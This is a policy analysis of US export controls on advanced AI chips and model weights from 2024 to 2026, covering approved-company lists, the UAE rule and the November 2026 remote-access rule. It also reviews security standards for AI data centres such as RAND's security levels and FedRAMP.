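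Company approvals also had geographic limits. Under the universal approval, a company could put no more than 25 percent of its computing power outside the listed countries, and no more than 7 percent in any one unlisted country. A Spanish company with 100,000 identical chips could have placed up to 7,000 in Brazil.

A country's entry should lapse if its government repeals its export controls or stops enforcing them. In practice, deciding to remove a country is slow and awkward because removal punishes every honest company there and offends the government. A listing body would therefore presumably tolerate more from a country than from a company.

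### Where the weights may be kept

The parties in Madrid also hold the model weights, which no chip list tracks. Weights are harder to count than chips because they are files, and copies may sit in the data hall, in a backup elsewhere and on the developer's own machines. The BIS rule of January 2025 included a separate control for weights.

The control applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations whose weights the developer had not published. Sending those weights to anyone abroad required a licence, and for most destinations BIS would presume against granting one. An exception covered recipients headquartered in the United States or one of the 18 listed countries, provided any ultimate parent was also headquartered in one of these countries. Such a recipient could keep the weights in any country except Macau and those under a US arms embargo, which include China.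 According to Perkins Coie, the sender also had to make sure that the storage facility had certain security measures covering chips, data, AI-specific cybersecurity and staff.

The permission therefore depended on the nationality of whoever held the weights, then on the country where they were stored, then on the building. If the small Spanish firm held them in Madrid, the exception would have applied as long as the building met the security conditions. If the fund from Abu Dhabi then bought the firm, the exception would no longer have applied, even with the same staff and the same security. The large American cloud company could have stored the same weights in Brazil.

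That result is strange if the only aim is to stop burglars and hackers. It makes more sense if the worry is that a foreign owner could order its subsidiary to hand over the weights, which locks can't prevent. The rule still let people use the models remotely through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to a model on the host's machines. It also left out closed models weaker than the best open-weight model, since a thief could download the better one. Each stronger open-weight release could therefore have freed some closed models from the control.

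BIS never enforced the control before removing it in November 2026, so nobody found out how well the storage conditions worked.

### The lists that developers keep

Developers also decide where their models go, through lists of the countries where they offer service and agreements with the clouds that carry their models. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish country lists. These lists cover the customer's location but not the location of the weights, so a customer in an approved country may get an answer from a data centre in another country.

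Location is a poor guide to who the customer is, so Anthropic changed its terms in September 2025 to bar companies more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from places it does not serve, such as China, wherever the subsidiary operates. BIS tests a company's headquarters and parent company for the same reason.

The list of clouds is short. Anthropic offered its Claude models through Amazon's and Google's clouds and, from November 2025, through Microsoft's. When a developer chooses a cloud, it approves a company by contract. Whether that approval extends to the landlord or the contractor in a case like Madrid depends on what the developer negotiated, which customers usually can't see.

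A developer's country list can also conflict with its choice of clouds. In 2024 OpenAI moved to block API traffic from China, which was not on its list of supported countries. Microsoft, which sold OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, said nothing had changed for its eligible customers in China. They could keep using the models on machines outside the country, under Microsoft's terms.

Government lists of companies leave a similar gap. The UAE list includes Amazon, Google and Microsoft but not Anthropic. If one of the three served Claude from a data centre in Abu Dhabi, BIS would have approved the host without considering the developer.

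## The lists in United States export law, 2024 to 2026

In the nearly two years before the UAE list, American officials designed a scheme for approving data centres in most of the world, dropped it, then drafted and withdrew a different one.

In late 2023, a year after it restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, BIS began to require licences to ship them to dozens of other countries, including the Gulf states, because Chinese companies might get the chips through those countries. Even a cloud company in Abu Dhabi with no Chinese customers had to wait for a licence.

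Since 2007, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had spared some trusted buyers that wait by keeping a list of Validated End-Users (VEUs), foreign companies that could receive specified goods without individual licences. The best-known entries were foreign-owned chip factories in China. On October 2, 2024, BIS opened the programme to data centres under the name Data Center VEU. The rule's stated aim was "trusted ecosystems for the responsible use of advanced computing integrated circuits".

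### October 2024: one data centre at a time

A data-centre company could apply itself, or a chip seller could apply on its behalf. The applicant had to disclose its owners, its dealings with governments and armed forces, its current and expected customers, how much computing power it wanted, and how it protected its building and network. It also had to agree to on-site reviews by American officials. Data centres in countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, could not apply.

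Applicants couldn't control one of the conditions. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that the "host country" also had to assure the US government that the technology would be "safe and secure". A Kazakh company with excellent security could therefore fail because its government wouldn't give the assurance, or because the US government didn't believe it. The condition makes some sense, since local police can search for chips that disappear from a warehouse and BIS can't.

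A committee of officials from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy decided which companies to add. It had 30 days from receiving a complete application, and all its members had to agree before BIS could add a company. BIS then had to publish the company's name, the goods it could receive and the approved locations in a supplement to the export regulations, where any chip seller could look them up.

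BIS seems never to have listed a data centre. None appears among the published entries, which were for factories and other companies in China and India. This is probably mostly because BIS rewrote the scheme after fifteen weeks and announced four months later that it would not enforce the rewrite, which gave applicants good reason to wait. Large buyers could also get export licences outside the scheme. Microsoft said in November 2025 that Commerce had licensed it that September to ship chips equivalent to 60,400 of Nvidia's older A100s to the UAE.

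So there is no evidence on how well the committee would have picked data centres for Data Center VEU, or whether it would have been too strict or too lax.

### January 2025: approval with quotas

BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule on January 15, 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. The rule extended the licence requirement for advanced chips to the whole world, created several ways round it, and split Data Center VEU in two. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a "universal" VEU could build almost anywhere, while a "national" VEU could build only in specified locations. Companies from any country not under an arms embargo could apply for national approval.

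The numbers below convert the limits, which BIS set in TPP, into H100s at 15,832 TPP each.

| Route | Who could use it | Limit | In H100s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Country exception | Companies from the US and the 18 countries, for use there | None | None |
| Universal VEU | The same companies, building elsewhere | 25 percent of the company's computing power outside the listed countries, 7 percent in any one of those outside | Depends on the company |
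| National VEU | Companies from other countries, if not under embargo | About 5 billion TPP per country by the end of 2027 | 320,000 |
| Low-volume exception | Most individual buyers outside the embargoed countries | 26.9 million TPP a year | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licence | Everyone else in an unlisted country | 790 million TPP for the whole country, 2025 to 2027 | 50,000 |

An order of 10,000 H100s by a Kenyan cloud company would have been about six times what the low-volume exception allowed in a year. Under ordinary licences, the order would have used a fifth of Kenya's quota, and BIS would have refused further applications once other buyers had used the rest. A national VEU approval would have given the company its own ceiling, separate from Kenya's quota and more than six times as high.

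Under the October scheme, approval saved a company time and paperwork, but an unapproved company could still get as many chips as officials were willing to license. Under the January rule, an unapproved company outside the listed countries could not build a very large data centre. A training run of 10<sup>26</sup> calculations over 90 days would need 38,000 to 60,000 H100s, and the country quota of 50,000 falls within that range.

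American companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. A company with chips worth a million H100s had to keep 500,000 at home and could put up to 7 percent, or 70,000, in Kenya, which is more than all the ordinary licence-holders there could have had combined. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes one aim as keeping most AI data centres in the United States and allied countries, and these limits are consistent with that aim. The 7 percent limit also favoured the companies that were already largest, because it allowed them more chips.

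BIS also set baseline security requirements for approved companies. They had to protect their networks to roughly the standard that federal agencies demand of clouds holding their most sensitive unclassified data, and meet requirements for their buildings and staff. According to GAO, the audit office of Congress, companies had to comply with most of the rule from May 15, 2025, but with some provisions only from January 15, 2026. The later date applied to the security requirements.

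Neither date mattered, because on May 13, 2025, two days before the first, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. BIS called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic". The first complaint seems fair, since the rule had five routes and even the one for small buyers required reporting. According to JD Supra, the buyer had to supply a certificate, and notices were required when it reached its annual limit and before any shipment of 3.2 million TPP or more, which is only about 200 H100s. Complexity was a reason to simplify the quotas, but BIS gave no reason for thinking that inspecting data centres in advance was a mistake, and it dropped the inspections with the rest of the rule.

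### Eighteen months on paper

The rule stayed in the regulations after BIS stopped enforcing it. According to the UAE rule in the Federal Register, BIS in the meantime enforced the licence requirement only for certain groups of countries, mostly those where it had applied before 2025, and for companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another arms-embargoed country, wherever they operated. A seller who shipped 10,000 H100s to Kenya without a licence was still breaking the written rule, and was relying on a press release for assurance that BIS would not enforce it.

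That left sellers with legal risk, because the government normally has five years to bring an export case and a later administration might read the rule differently. The law firm Pillsbury said companies were left to make "risk-based decisions for compliance". Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, challenged the announcement in November 2025 by asking the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, to determine whether the press release was itself a "rule". An agency must send a new rule to Congress before it can take effect.

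A replacement for the Diffusion Rule appeared close in early 2026. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026) reported that on February 26 the White House office that reviews regulations received a final rule from BIS called "AI Action Plan Implementation". The government's published agenda had promised a "more streamlined framework" to replace the Diffusion Rule.

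The draft, as Bloomberg described it in early March, would again have required American approval for chip exports to almost anywhere, with the scrutiny depending on the size of the purchase. Orders of up to 1,000 Nvidia GB300 chips would have had a fairly simple review. Companies building larger clusters would have needed clearance before applying for a licence, and might have had to explain their business model or admit American inspectors. If more than 200,000 GB300s were going to one company in one country, the host government would have had to make security promises and invest in American AI.

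This draft had no published list of approved buyers, but clearance in advance comes close to one. A company that had cleared the middle tier would have passed a check on itself and still needed a licence for the goods, although the two procedures are usually alternatives. The top tier turned approval into a negotiation between governments, and the request for investment had nothing to do with whether the chips would be safe.

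Commerce withdrew the draft in mid-March, about two weeks after sending it for review, but kept its plan to replace the Diffusion Rule. The midyear review by Miller & Chevalier (2026) noted that BIS still expected to rescind the rule formally by the end of the fiscal year, September 30. BIS rescinded it seven weeks after that date, having first dealt with one country separately.

### July 2026: the UAE

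The United States and the UAE agreed to cooperate on AI in May 2025, the month BIS abandoned the Diffusion Rule. The July 2026 rule carried out part of that agreement. It moved the UAE out of two groups of countries that BIS watches for missile and chemical or biological risks and into a group made up mostly of close allies.

BIS had still been enforcing the chip licence requirement for the UAE only because of missile risk, so the move alone would have ended enforcement for the whole country. BIS therefore said it would keep enforcing the requirement there, except for recipients on a new list, supplement no. 8 to part 740 of the export regulations. The list has three groups, with different privileges.

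| Group | Advanced chips without a licence | Other controlled goods under the allies' exception | Expiry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UAE government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes | None stated |
| G42 and Core42 | Yes | No | April 6, 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and X.AI, with their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | None stated |

The allies' exception, formally Strategic Trade Authorization, covers certain military items, satellites and industrial equipment. BIS gives thermal imaging cameras as an example of what a company may need when it builds a data centre. Microsoft can use the exception to bring those cameras to Abu Dhabi to guard its chips. G42, which is also building there, can receive the chips but cannot use the exception to get the cameras.

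The two Emirati companies have 270 days after the rule takes effect to become "U.S. companies". BIS does not explain what this would involve. It could mean moving a headquarters, selling a majority of the shares or simply setting up a new parent company in Delaware, and these would affect control of the chips very differently.

BIS's loose test for new applicants may not cover chips. The passage about "compliance capabilities and track record" concerns requests to use the allies' exception. For companies that only want chips, BIS points to the same procedure, a request for an advisory opinion, but gives no criteria. Officials would presumably look at the same things. The Commerce Secretary's 30-day deadline is firmer than the test but covers only the decision. After notifying a successful applicant, BIS has to "initiate the process" of adding the name, and the rule sets no date for finishing.

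Unlike Data Center VEU, the UAE rule doesn't require an applicant to disclose its customers, admit inspectors or report its stock of chips, though BIS could perhaps attach such conditions to a particular approval. The Secretary of Commerce decides instead of a committee of four departments, and must consult two other officials, who have no veto.

BIS justified the new status mostly by the UAE's relationship with the United States. It cited the UAE's designation as a Major Defense Partner in 2024, its help against Iran and its investments of more than $1 trillion in the United States. It also gave two reasons that have more to do with chips, which are that the UAE has its own export controls and that BIS keeps an export control officer there, but these too are reasons to trust the UAE's officials in general. BIS offered no finding about the security of any data centre or the conduct of any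 of the ten named companies. How it chose those ten is disputed.

BIS expected the whole rule, including the parts unrelated to AI, to reduce licence applications by only about 50 a year, saving 25 hours of form-filling and $950. A listed company also gains speed and predictability, which can be worth a great deal to a firm with a power contract and an empty data hall. An informal route is also open to unlisted companies that have the US government's goodwill. BIS announced that it "intends to favorably review" licence applications involving MGX, an Emirati investment company. MGX still has to apply each time, but sellers can expect a favourable answer.

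### November 2026: chips, places and customers

The general replacement for the Diffusion Rule took effect on November 19, 2026. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work on the rule and wrote its text. WilmerHale interprets this unusual statement as a sign that the government was split over whether to issue the rule.

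The rule removed the worldwide licence requirement, the quotas, the low-volume exception and both kinds of Data Center VEU. Nobody seems to have been on the Data Center VEU list, so no data centre lost an approval. Morrison Foerster point out that BIS kept an exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of its control over chips made abroad with American technology, both from January 2025.

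BIS then added two licence requirements, one based on where the chips go and one based on who uses them.

The first covers Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. In the rule's text, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) described these countries as having a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Concern about Southeast Asia predates the rule. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes that four of the five had become regular top-ten importers of AI chips as controls on China tightened, far out of proportion to their economies. Officials will judge applications case by case. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) says they will consider how effective the country's own export controls are and how well it works with BIS on enforcement. Commerce can add countries, and it has threatened those that tolerate evasion with import restrictions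 or a lower standing in the export rules.

The exemption for companies with an American headquarters or parent applies only if the seller sends BIS monthly reports with details of the products and parties. It works like an approved list without names, since any such company qualifies without an application or inspection. The exemption covers a small American start-up with a rented hall in Johor but not a well-run Singaporean bank with its own data centre, probably because American courts and regulators can reach the start-up's owners and assets. That helps if officials later catch a diversion, but it is little evidence that the hall is secure.

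The second requirement applies worldwide and depends on who the data centre's customers are. A seller needs a licence if it knows that the chips are going to a data centre that gives companies from China, Macau or another embargoed country access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP, equivalent to 758 H100s. The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, counts 22 countries in the embargoed group, including Russia, Iran and North Korea. If a data centre won't answer the seller's questions about its customers, that counts against the sale. WilmerHale notes that the requirement has no exception for data centres run by American companies.

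Putting the two together gives results like these for H100s.

| Sale or use | Licence? |
| --- | --- |
| 1,000 chips to a Malaysian company with only Malaysian customers | Yes, because of the destination |
| 1,000 chips to Microsoft's Malaysian subsidiary, same customers | No, but the seller reports monthly |
| The same sale, if Microsoft will rent 800 of them to a Chinese developer | Yes, because of the customer |
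| 1,000 chips to a Portuguese company with European customers | No |
| 1,000 chips to Core42 for customers in the UAE | No, because Core42 is on the list |
| The same sale, if Core42 will rent 800 of them to a Chinese developer | Yes, because of the customer |

The last row follows from combining the two rules. BIS made clear in July that being on the UAE list does not override the licence requirements in part 744 of the regulations, and in November it added the new control on data centres to that part, as section 744.24. Approval for the UAE therefore determines who may hold the chips, but Core42 faces the same restrictions as any other data centre on renting them to Chinese companies.

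A data centre can give Chinese companies unlimited computing power for "commercial recommender systems", the software that suggests products or videos to users, provided that somebody reports the arrangement to BIS. The system must be used for nothing else, and it can't generate new content. Recommender systems run on the same chips as language models, so the exemption works only if the data centre or BIS can tell what a customer is running.

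### Is 758 chips a lot?

WilmerHale call the threshold "notably low", and the Diffusion Rule's low-volume exception would have let a single buyer receive more than twice as much each year. Most commercial cloud companies with a few Chinese clients will have to take the threshold into account. It also applies to a data centre's Chinese customers combined. If ten Chinese start-ups each rent 80 H100s from the same data centre, the data centre exceeds the threshold, even though none of the start-ups has anything like a large cluster.

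However, the threshold still allows a patient developer to use a lot of compute. Aggregate TPP measures the capacity of the chips but not how long a customer uses them, so a data centre apparently needs a licence to rent 800 H100s to a Chinese company for one weekend, but not to rent it 700 for three years. The final training run of DeepSeek's V3, a model that surprised the industry, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on comparable chips. A customer with 700 H100s could match that in about 4,000 hours, or less than six months. That is slow for a company racing its rivals, and it leaves out all the experiments that come before a final run.

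The customer could also split its order among several data centres. BIS accounts for this when the data centres are linked, by adding up their capacity. But if a Chinese company rents 700 chips from each of three unconnected operators, none exceeds the threshold, and each may be unaware of the others. Egan and Heim's 2023 proposal handled duration better because it counted total calculations, but it had the same weakness against split orders.

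A lower threshold would catch more of this but require many more licences, which BIS would have to process. The comment period on the rule runs into January 2027, and Morrison Foerster single out the threshold and the adding together of linked sites as issues for companies to raise.

### Controlling rentals through the chips

For a new sale, the customer requirement has a fairly conventional legal basis. BIS has power over chip exports, and the rule makes the licence depend on what the buyer will do with the chip. Many older export rules work the same way.

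Chips that are already abroad are harder to control. Suppose a Thai data centre bought 5,000 H100s in 2024, when no licence was necessary, and in 2027 starts renting 2,000 of them to a company in Shanghai. The chips stay in the same racks with the same owner and only data crosses a border, so nobody exports anything in the ordinary sense. BIS's earlier advice put such rentals outside its rules.

BIS avoids this problem by relying on the term "transfer". Export law already covers a change in the use of a controlled item within a foreign country, and BIS now treats a switch from permitted customers to restricted ones as such a change. The Thai company would therefore need a licence for a "transfer (in-country)", even though the chips never moved. The rule covers rental only as a use of controlled chips, so it does not cover a rental service without any American-controlled chips.

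BIS's reading has some merit. The use of a chip in a data centre changes when its output goes to different people, and a rule that covered only the shipment of chips would be easy to avoid. The case against the reading comes largely from BIS's own conduct. WilmerHale observe that BIS had pressed Congress to pass a law on remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one, and then acted without it. They find it unclear whether BIS has the authority for every part of the rule.

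The weakest part may be the treatment of data centres that already serve Chinese companies on a large scale. These data centres have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence to continue, or they "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale note that BIS doesn't identify which prohibition such a licence would lift. The threat could still work, because operators that expect to buy the next generation of Nvidia chips will not want to go to court over whether BIS was entitled to cut off their supply.

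BIS's October 2023 rule barred sending advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China. BIS now maintains that this phrase always covered some sales to data centres abroad whose computing power went mainly to a Chinese company, and it has invited companies that broke the rule to report themselves. Many had understood that the phrase did not cover such sales. The National Law Review article is openly sarcastic about the claim, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about past deployments "contestable". A company that rented chips to Chinese customers in 2024, after reading BIS's published advice on cloud services, has some reason to feel misled.

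If a court rejected the argument about transfers, the controls on new shipments would probably survive, and BIS would still have most of its leverage over companies that need more chips. It would lose its leverage over data centres that need no more. Those data centres will matter less as their chips age, but an H100 bought in 2024 was still useful in 2026, and the DeepSeek calculation above involves only 700 of them.

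The Remote Access Security Act would settle the question of authority. The House of Representatives passed it in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, but it had not become law when the November rule came out. The bill would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, from which BIS draws most of its powers, so that Commerce could control foreign adversaries' remote access to restricted technology as it controls exports. Commerce could then require a licence for the rental itself. Officials would no longer need to describe a new customer as a transfer of hardware, and the Thai company's duty would be the same regardless of when it bought its chips.

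The bill would give BIS a power and let the agency decide how to use it. BIS could write the November threshold into a rule on rentals, lower it, or go back to approving data centres in advance, this time as suppliers of computing power as well as recipients of chips. If the Senate doesn't act before that Congress ends on January 3, 2027, supporters will have to introduce the bill again.

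## Security criteria and certification

If BIS resumed approving data centres in advance, it would have to decide what a host must prove about its security, who judges the proof and what counts as evidence. Most of the AI security criteria that researchers and officials have written build on one report about theft.

### Five levels of attacker

The American research organisation RAND (2024) proposed five security levels for model weights, SL1 to SL5. A system's level depends on the strongest class of attacker it can probably stop. The researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. They listed 38 ways of stealing weights, from guessing passwords to armed break-ins, and estimated which attackers could carry out each one.

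| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, access logs, an ordinary cloud data centre |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Guards, weights kept only on servers, keys held in a management system |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Approval by several people for sensitive access, sweeps for hidden devices |
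| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, encryption of weights while in use |
| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states put first | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone |

The levels are cumulative, so an SL3 system also meets the requirements of SL1 and SL2. Strength in one area doesn't make up for weakness in another, because a host with excellent network security can still have the weights stolen from a forgotten backup. A certifier should therefore publish a host's lowest mark, since an average would be misleading.

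RAND's security levels begin to address threats from a host's own employees only at SL3. RAND considers insiders one of the biggest risks to an SL2 system, but the SL2 measures aren't designed to stop them. An SL2 certificate therefore can't assure a listing body that a model is protected from theft by a bribed technician, however thorough the audit.

The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, differed over the details of SL3, and disagreed deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. An SL2 certificate can therefore rest on near-consensus, but an SL4 certificate depends on one side of a dispute that few people outside intelligence agencies have the evidence to settle. RAND judged that nobody could reach SL5 at the time, and it offered its measures as benchmarks, not as a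 "compliance regime".

### From levels to standards

A benchmark entry such as "multiparty authorization" is too vague to certify against. An assessor needs to know how many people must approve, which actions need approval and what record the system keeps. General security standards are often that specific, and many hosts already follow them. But the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) found that the common ones were not designed for AI training.

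Existing standards don't cover model checkpoints well. During a long training run the developer regularly saves the model so that it can restart after a fault, and each saved file is a portable copy of the weights. Ordinary security products inspect traffic as it enters or leaves a building, but a training cluster moves most of its data between chips inside, too fast for the usual inspection. Each server also has a small management computer that controls it from below the operating system, so an attacker who gets into the management network may be able to take over the whole cluster. The foundation recommends starting from an existing catalogue of controls and adding what AI needs.

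The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for new technical standards for high-security AI data centres. The Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, the National Security Council and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) were to lead the work, according to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2025). A year later NIST published a first draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026). It analyses threats to the computing environment (machines, storage and access systems) and leaves the building, the power and cooling equipment, the supply chain and the staff to a separate project. A host could therefore follow every recommendation in the draft without showing how it vets technicians.

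More security criteria are on the way. The agenda of a July 2026 workshop at NIST (2026) lists talks on a RAND standard for SL3 and on a framework from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of NIST that deals with AI companies. SL3 may be the most useful level for an approved list, because it is the lowest that covers insider threats and the highest on which experts roughly agree.

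The most detailed public text is for SL5. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published *SL5 Standard for AI Security* as a preliminary draft for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group whose contributors include security officers from Anthropic and OpenAI. They want AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and they assume an attacker with a thousand skilled people, several years and up to $1 billion.

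The draft puts the weights in "enclaves", isolated groups of machines that run only tested and signed software. Each enclave stays within a single building, and a physical limit on its outgoing connection makes stealing a model over the network very slow. Data too large for the connection has to be moved on encrypted disks. This conflicts with training across distant sites, for which Microsoft has already built data centres. Thiergart and colleagues concede that such training may be infeasible under their rule, and suggest that developers might carry updates between sites on disks once a day.

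RAND has also extended its own framework in two papers. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes purpose-built SL5 sites that only serve finished models and use links that carry data in one direction. These sites are easier to secure than training sites because the weights rarely need to move. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* sets out five parallel levels for protecting the ideas behind a model. An employee can reveal those ideas in a short conversation, so a host might protect the weights perfectly and still leak what a rival most wants.

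### What developers promise and what they reach

Developers also make their own security commitments. In 2025 Anthropic's standard for its most capable models covered criminal groups, terrorists and corporate spies. It excluded state programmes that specifically target the company, as well as about ten other groups with state-level resources. In May 2025 Anthropic also excluded sophisticated insiders, such as employees with standing access to systems that handle weights. The standard therefore fell short of RAND's SL3, which adds protection against insiders to SL2. One clause covered outside hosts by requiring Anthropic to document how a model would meet the standard in a partner's environment. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026.

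A company can change a promise like this at any time, and a host's customers usually can't see whether the company has kept it. Developers also don't publish the level they have reached. In *Security*, a talk given in May 2025, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most frontier laboratories were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that a few might have started on SL4, and that some were much lower. She said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own hardware and laptops, which RAND's benchmark rules out from SL2 upwards.

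Her estimate comes from informal contact with the companies and is old enough to be out of date. It also covers laboratories, not data centres, so it doesn't establish what level the typical host has reached. A small cloud firm that rents out a few thousand chips may well be less secure than those laboratories. A list that required SL4 immediately would probably either have no providers on it or include some that didn't meet the standard.

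### How FedRAMP approves a cloud service

The United States already runs a large approval scheme for a different kind of host, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP). The General Services Administration (GSA) oversees FedRAMP, which approves cloud services for use by federal agencies, such as storage for the Department of Agriculture. BIS's abandoned 2025 rule took its network standard from FedRAMP.

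The company first works out its control baseline, the set of security measures it must have. FedRAMP draws these from NIST's catalogue, SP 800-53, and has long set three baselines according to how much damage a breach would do, with 156 controls at Low, 323 at Moderate and 410 at High. The company writes a security plan that explains how it meets each control and draws a boundary around the service it wants approved. The approval does not cover anything outside that boundary, including the company's other data centres.

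Next, the company hires an assessor. The assessor must be accredited, which means that the American Association for Laboratory Accreditation has checked its staff and methods and found it competent to certify others. The assessor examines documents, interviews engineers, tries to break in and writes a report on its findings. The company pays for the assessment, which creates a well-known conflict of interest. The company then lists the remaining weaknesses and the dates by which it will fix them.

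An official at the Department of Agriculture reads all this and decides whether to accept the remaining risk. If the official accepts it, they sign an authorisation to operate. FedRAMP does its own review and adds the service to a public marketplace, where other agencies can look it up.

When a second agency, such as the Department of Labor, wants the same storage, it saves by using the existing package instead of commissioning a new assessment. A 2022 law requires agencies to presume that the package is adequate, but a Labor official must still approve the service because Labor may store more sensitive data on it than the first agency does.

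Approval then depends on continuous monitoring. The company scans its systems for vulnerabilities every month and reports the results. It has 30 days to fix the most serious vulnerabilities and goes through a partial reassessment every year. An agency can withdraw its authorisation if the company falls behind.

FedRAMP authorisation was slow. GSA estimated that it took over a year on average in 2024, according to Nextgov's *GSA doubles FedRAMP authorizations compared to last year* (2025), and FedRAMP approved 49 services in that fiscal year. MeriTalk reported that the marketplace had 502 authorised services and 75 in progress in 2025, about fourteen years after the programme began. In January 2024, GAO found that agencies' and companies' estimates of the cost ranged from tens of thousands of dollars to millions, partly because nobody recorded costs consistently.

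For an AI host, delay would matter more than the assessment fee. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, a hall with 4,000 chips earns about $70 million a year. Leaving the chips idle for a year while waiting for approval would therefore cost far more than the assessment, and even a five-week wait would cost nearly $7 million.

GSA (2025) announced in August 2025 that a FedRAMP authorisation now took five weeks, and that the programme had approved 114 services in under ten months, more than double the previous year's total. FedRAMP's director credited a redesign called FedRAMP 20x. But only four services had come through 20x by then, so most of the improvement probably came from more routine changes. FedRAMP (2025) reports that it had put nearly all its staff to work on the backlog and cut its final review to under 30 days. The figures don't show whether the reviews were as good as before.

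### The redesign

Under the older process, known as Rev5, a company explains in prose how it meets each control. FedRAMP 20x replaces much of the prose with "Key Security Indicators", which software can check. For example, a company that might have written three paragraphs on how its administrators log in would instead supply an automatic test that every administrator's account uses a hardware key.

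FedRAMP first tested its 20x process on low-risk services. It received 26 complete packages in the summer of 2025, according to its *20x Phase 1 Recap*, but finished reviewing only 13 during the pilot because it hadn't expected so many. A second pilot, at the Moderate level, ran from November 2025 to March 2026. It drew 14 qualifying submissions, and FedRAMP granted the first approvals on March 6 (FedRAMP, 2026). FedRAMP limited entry to companies that had passed the first pilot, certain AI services and a few kinds of security tool.

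FedRAMP changed again in 2026. According to the consultancy Elevate Consult, all approved services now get one label, "FedRAMP Certified", and companies must choose between Rev5 and 20x. Knox Systems (2026), a vendor that sells help with the process, says that classes A to D are replacing the Low, Moderate and High levels and that the new rules become mandatory in January 2027. It counts 56 indicators at Low and 61 at Moderate.

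Automatic checks are well suited to catching configurations that drift. In a hall with 500 servers, software can find the one that somebody set up wrongly and check again an hour later. An annual audit would probably miss it. But the software relies on what the host's own systems report, and somebody at the host usually wrote the test, so an automatic pass can amount to frequent self-certification.

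FedRAMP approval would also leave a gap for AI. RAND's SL4 benchmark includes compliance with FedRAMP's High baseline, but only as one item among dozens. NIST's catalogue has a control called dual authorisation, which requires two people to approve a sensitive command. NIST doesn't include it in any of its standard baselines, and FedRAMP doesn't seem to have added it. The baselines do require a company to divide certain duties among its staff, but this is a weaker safeguard. A host could therefore pass at the highest level even if one trusted administrator could copy everything.

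### Who would judge an AI host

FedRAMP works partly because every approval has a customer with the authority to refuse it. It isn't obvious who would have that authority over a private data centre that trains private models. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) notes that the government has not designated data centres as critical infrastructure, so no federal agency is responsible for analysing new risks to them and coordinating with the industry. A RAND study of security rules in the nuclear, chemical and health sectors treats requirements, checking, enforcement and an institution capable of running them as separate necessities. Of these, AI hosting so far has mostly draft requirements.

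The SL5 draft adapts government rules for rooms that hold classified information. Under those rules a government official accredits the room, but the draft assigns this to the company's chief security officer or the site's security manager, so the accreditor works for the host or the developer. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that vetting staff to this standard may need the government's help.

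King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) in Saudi Arabia runs American AI chips in its Shaheen III supercomputer under an export licence. The consultancy Alvarez & Marsal, approved by the US Commerce Department, assesses KAUST's security as its "Third-Party Security Consultant". The firm's *Verifying the Stack* (2026) describes how KAUST built its checks directly from the licence conditions and proposes a permanent role for outside consultants such as Alvarez & Marsal.

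The paper discloses that interest, and that its team helped design the secure environment at G42, its other main example, while working for a different firm. It is therefore weak evidence that the checks work, but fairly good evidence that a host, a licensing agency and an outside assessor can agree on checks and still get a large machine running. The firm admits that both projects had unusual advantages, including individually negotiated licence conditions and support from heads of state. The paper does not settle who would accredit the consultants or who would be liable if they missed something.

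### Kinds of evidence

An assessor can draw on five kinds of evidence, and they differ more in what they cover than in how good they are.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The host's own statement | What the host has promised, and can be sued over | Whether the promise is true |
| Document audit | That rules exist and the records match them | Anything that left no record |
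| On-site inspection | How people, doors and machines respond to a test | The other days of the year |
| Hardware attestation | Which software a particular chip is running | Copies kept elsewhere, some physical attacks |
| Tests of the model's output | Whether users get the model they were promised | Almost everything about security |

For most questions about theft, the first three run from weakest to strongest. Attestation is harder to fake than any of them, but it applies to a narrower question. Output tests are the least useful for questions about theft but the most useful for checking the product, and their great advantage is that an outsider can run them without the host's cooperation.

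Hardware attestation is a signed report from a chip about what it is running. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip. When the machine starts, the hardware computes a "hash" of each piece of software it loads, a short fingerprint that changes if even one character is altered. A customer sends the chip a random number, so that the host can't send an old report, and the chip signs that number together with the fingerprints. The customer checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the fingerprints with those of the approved software.

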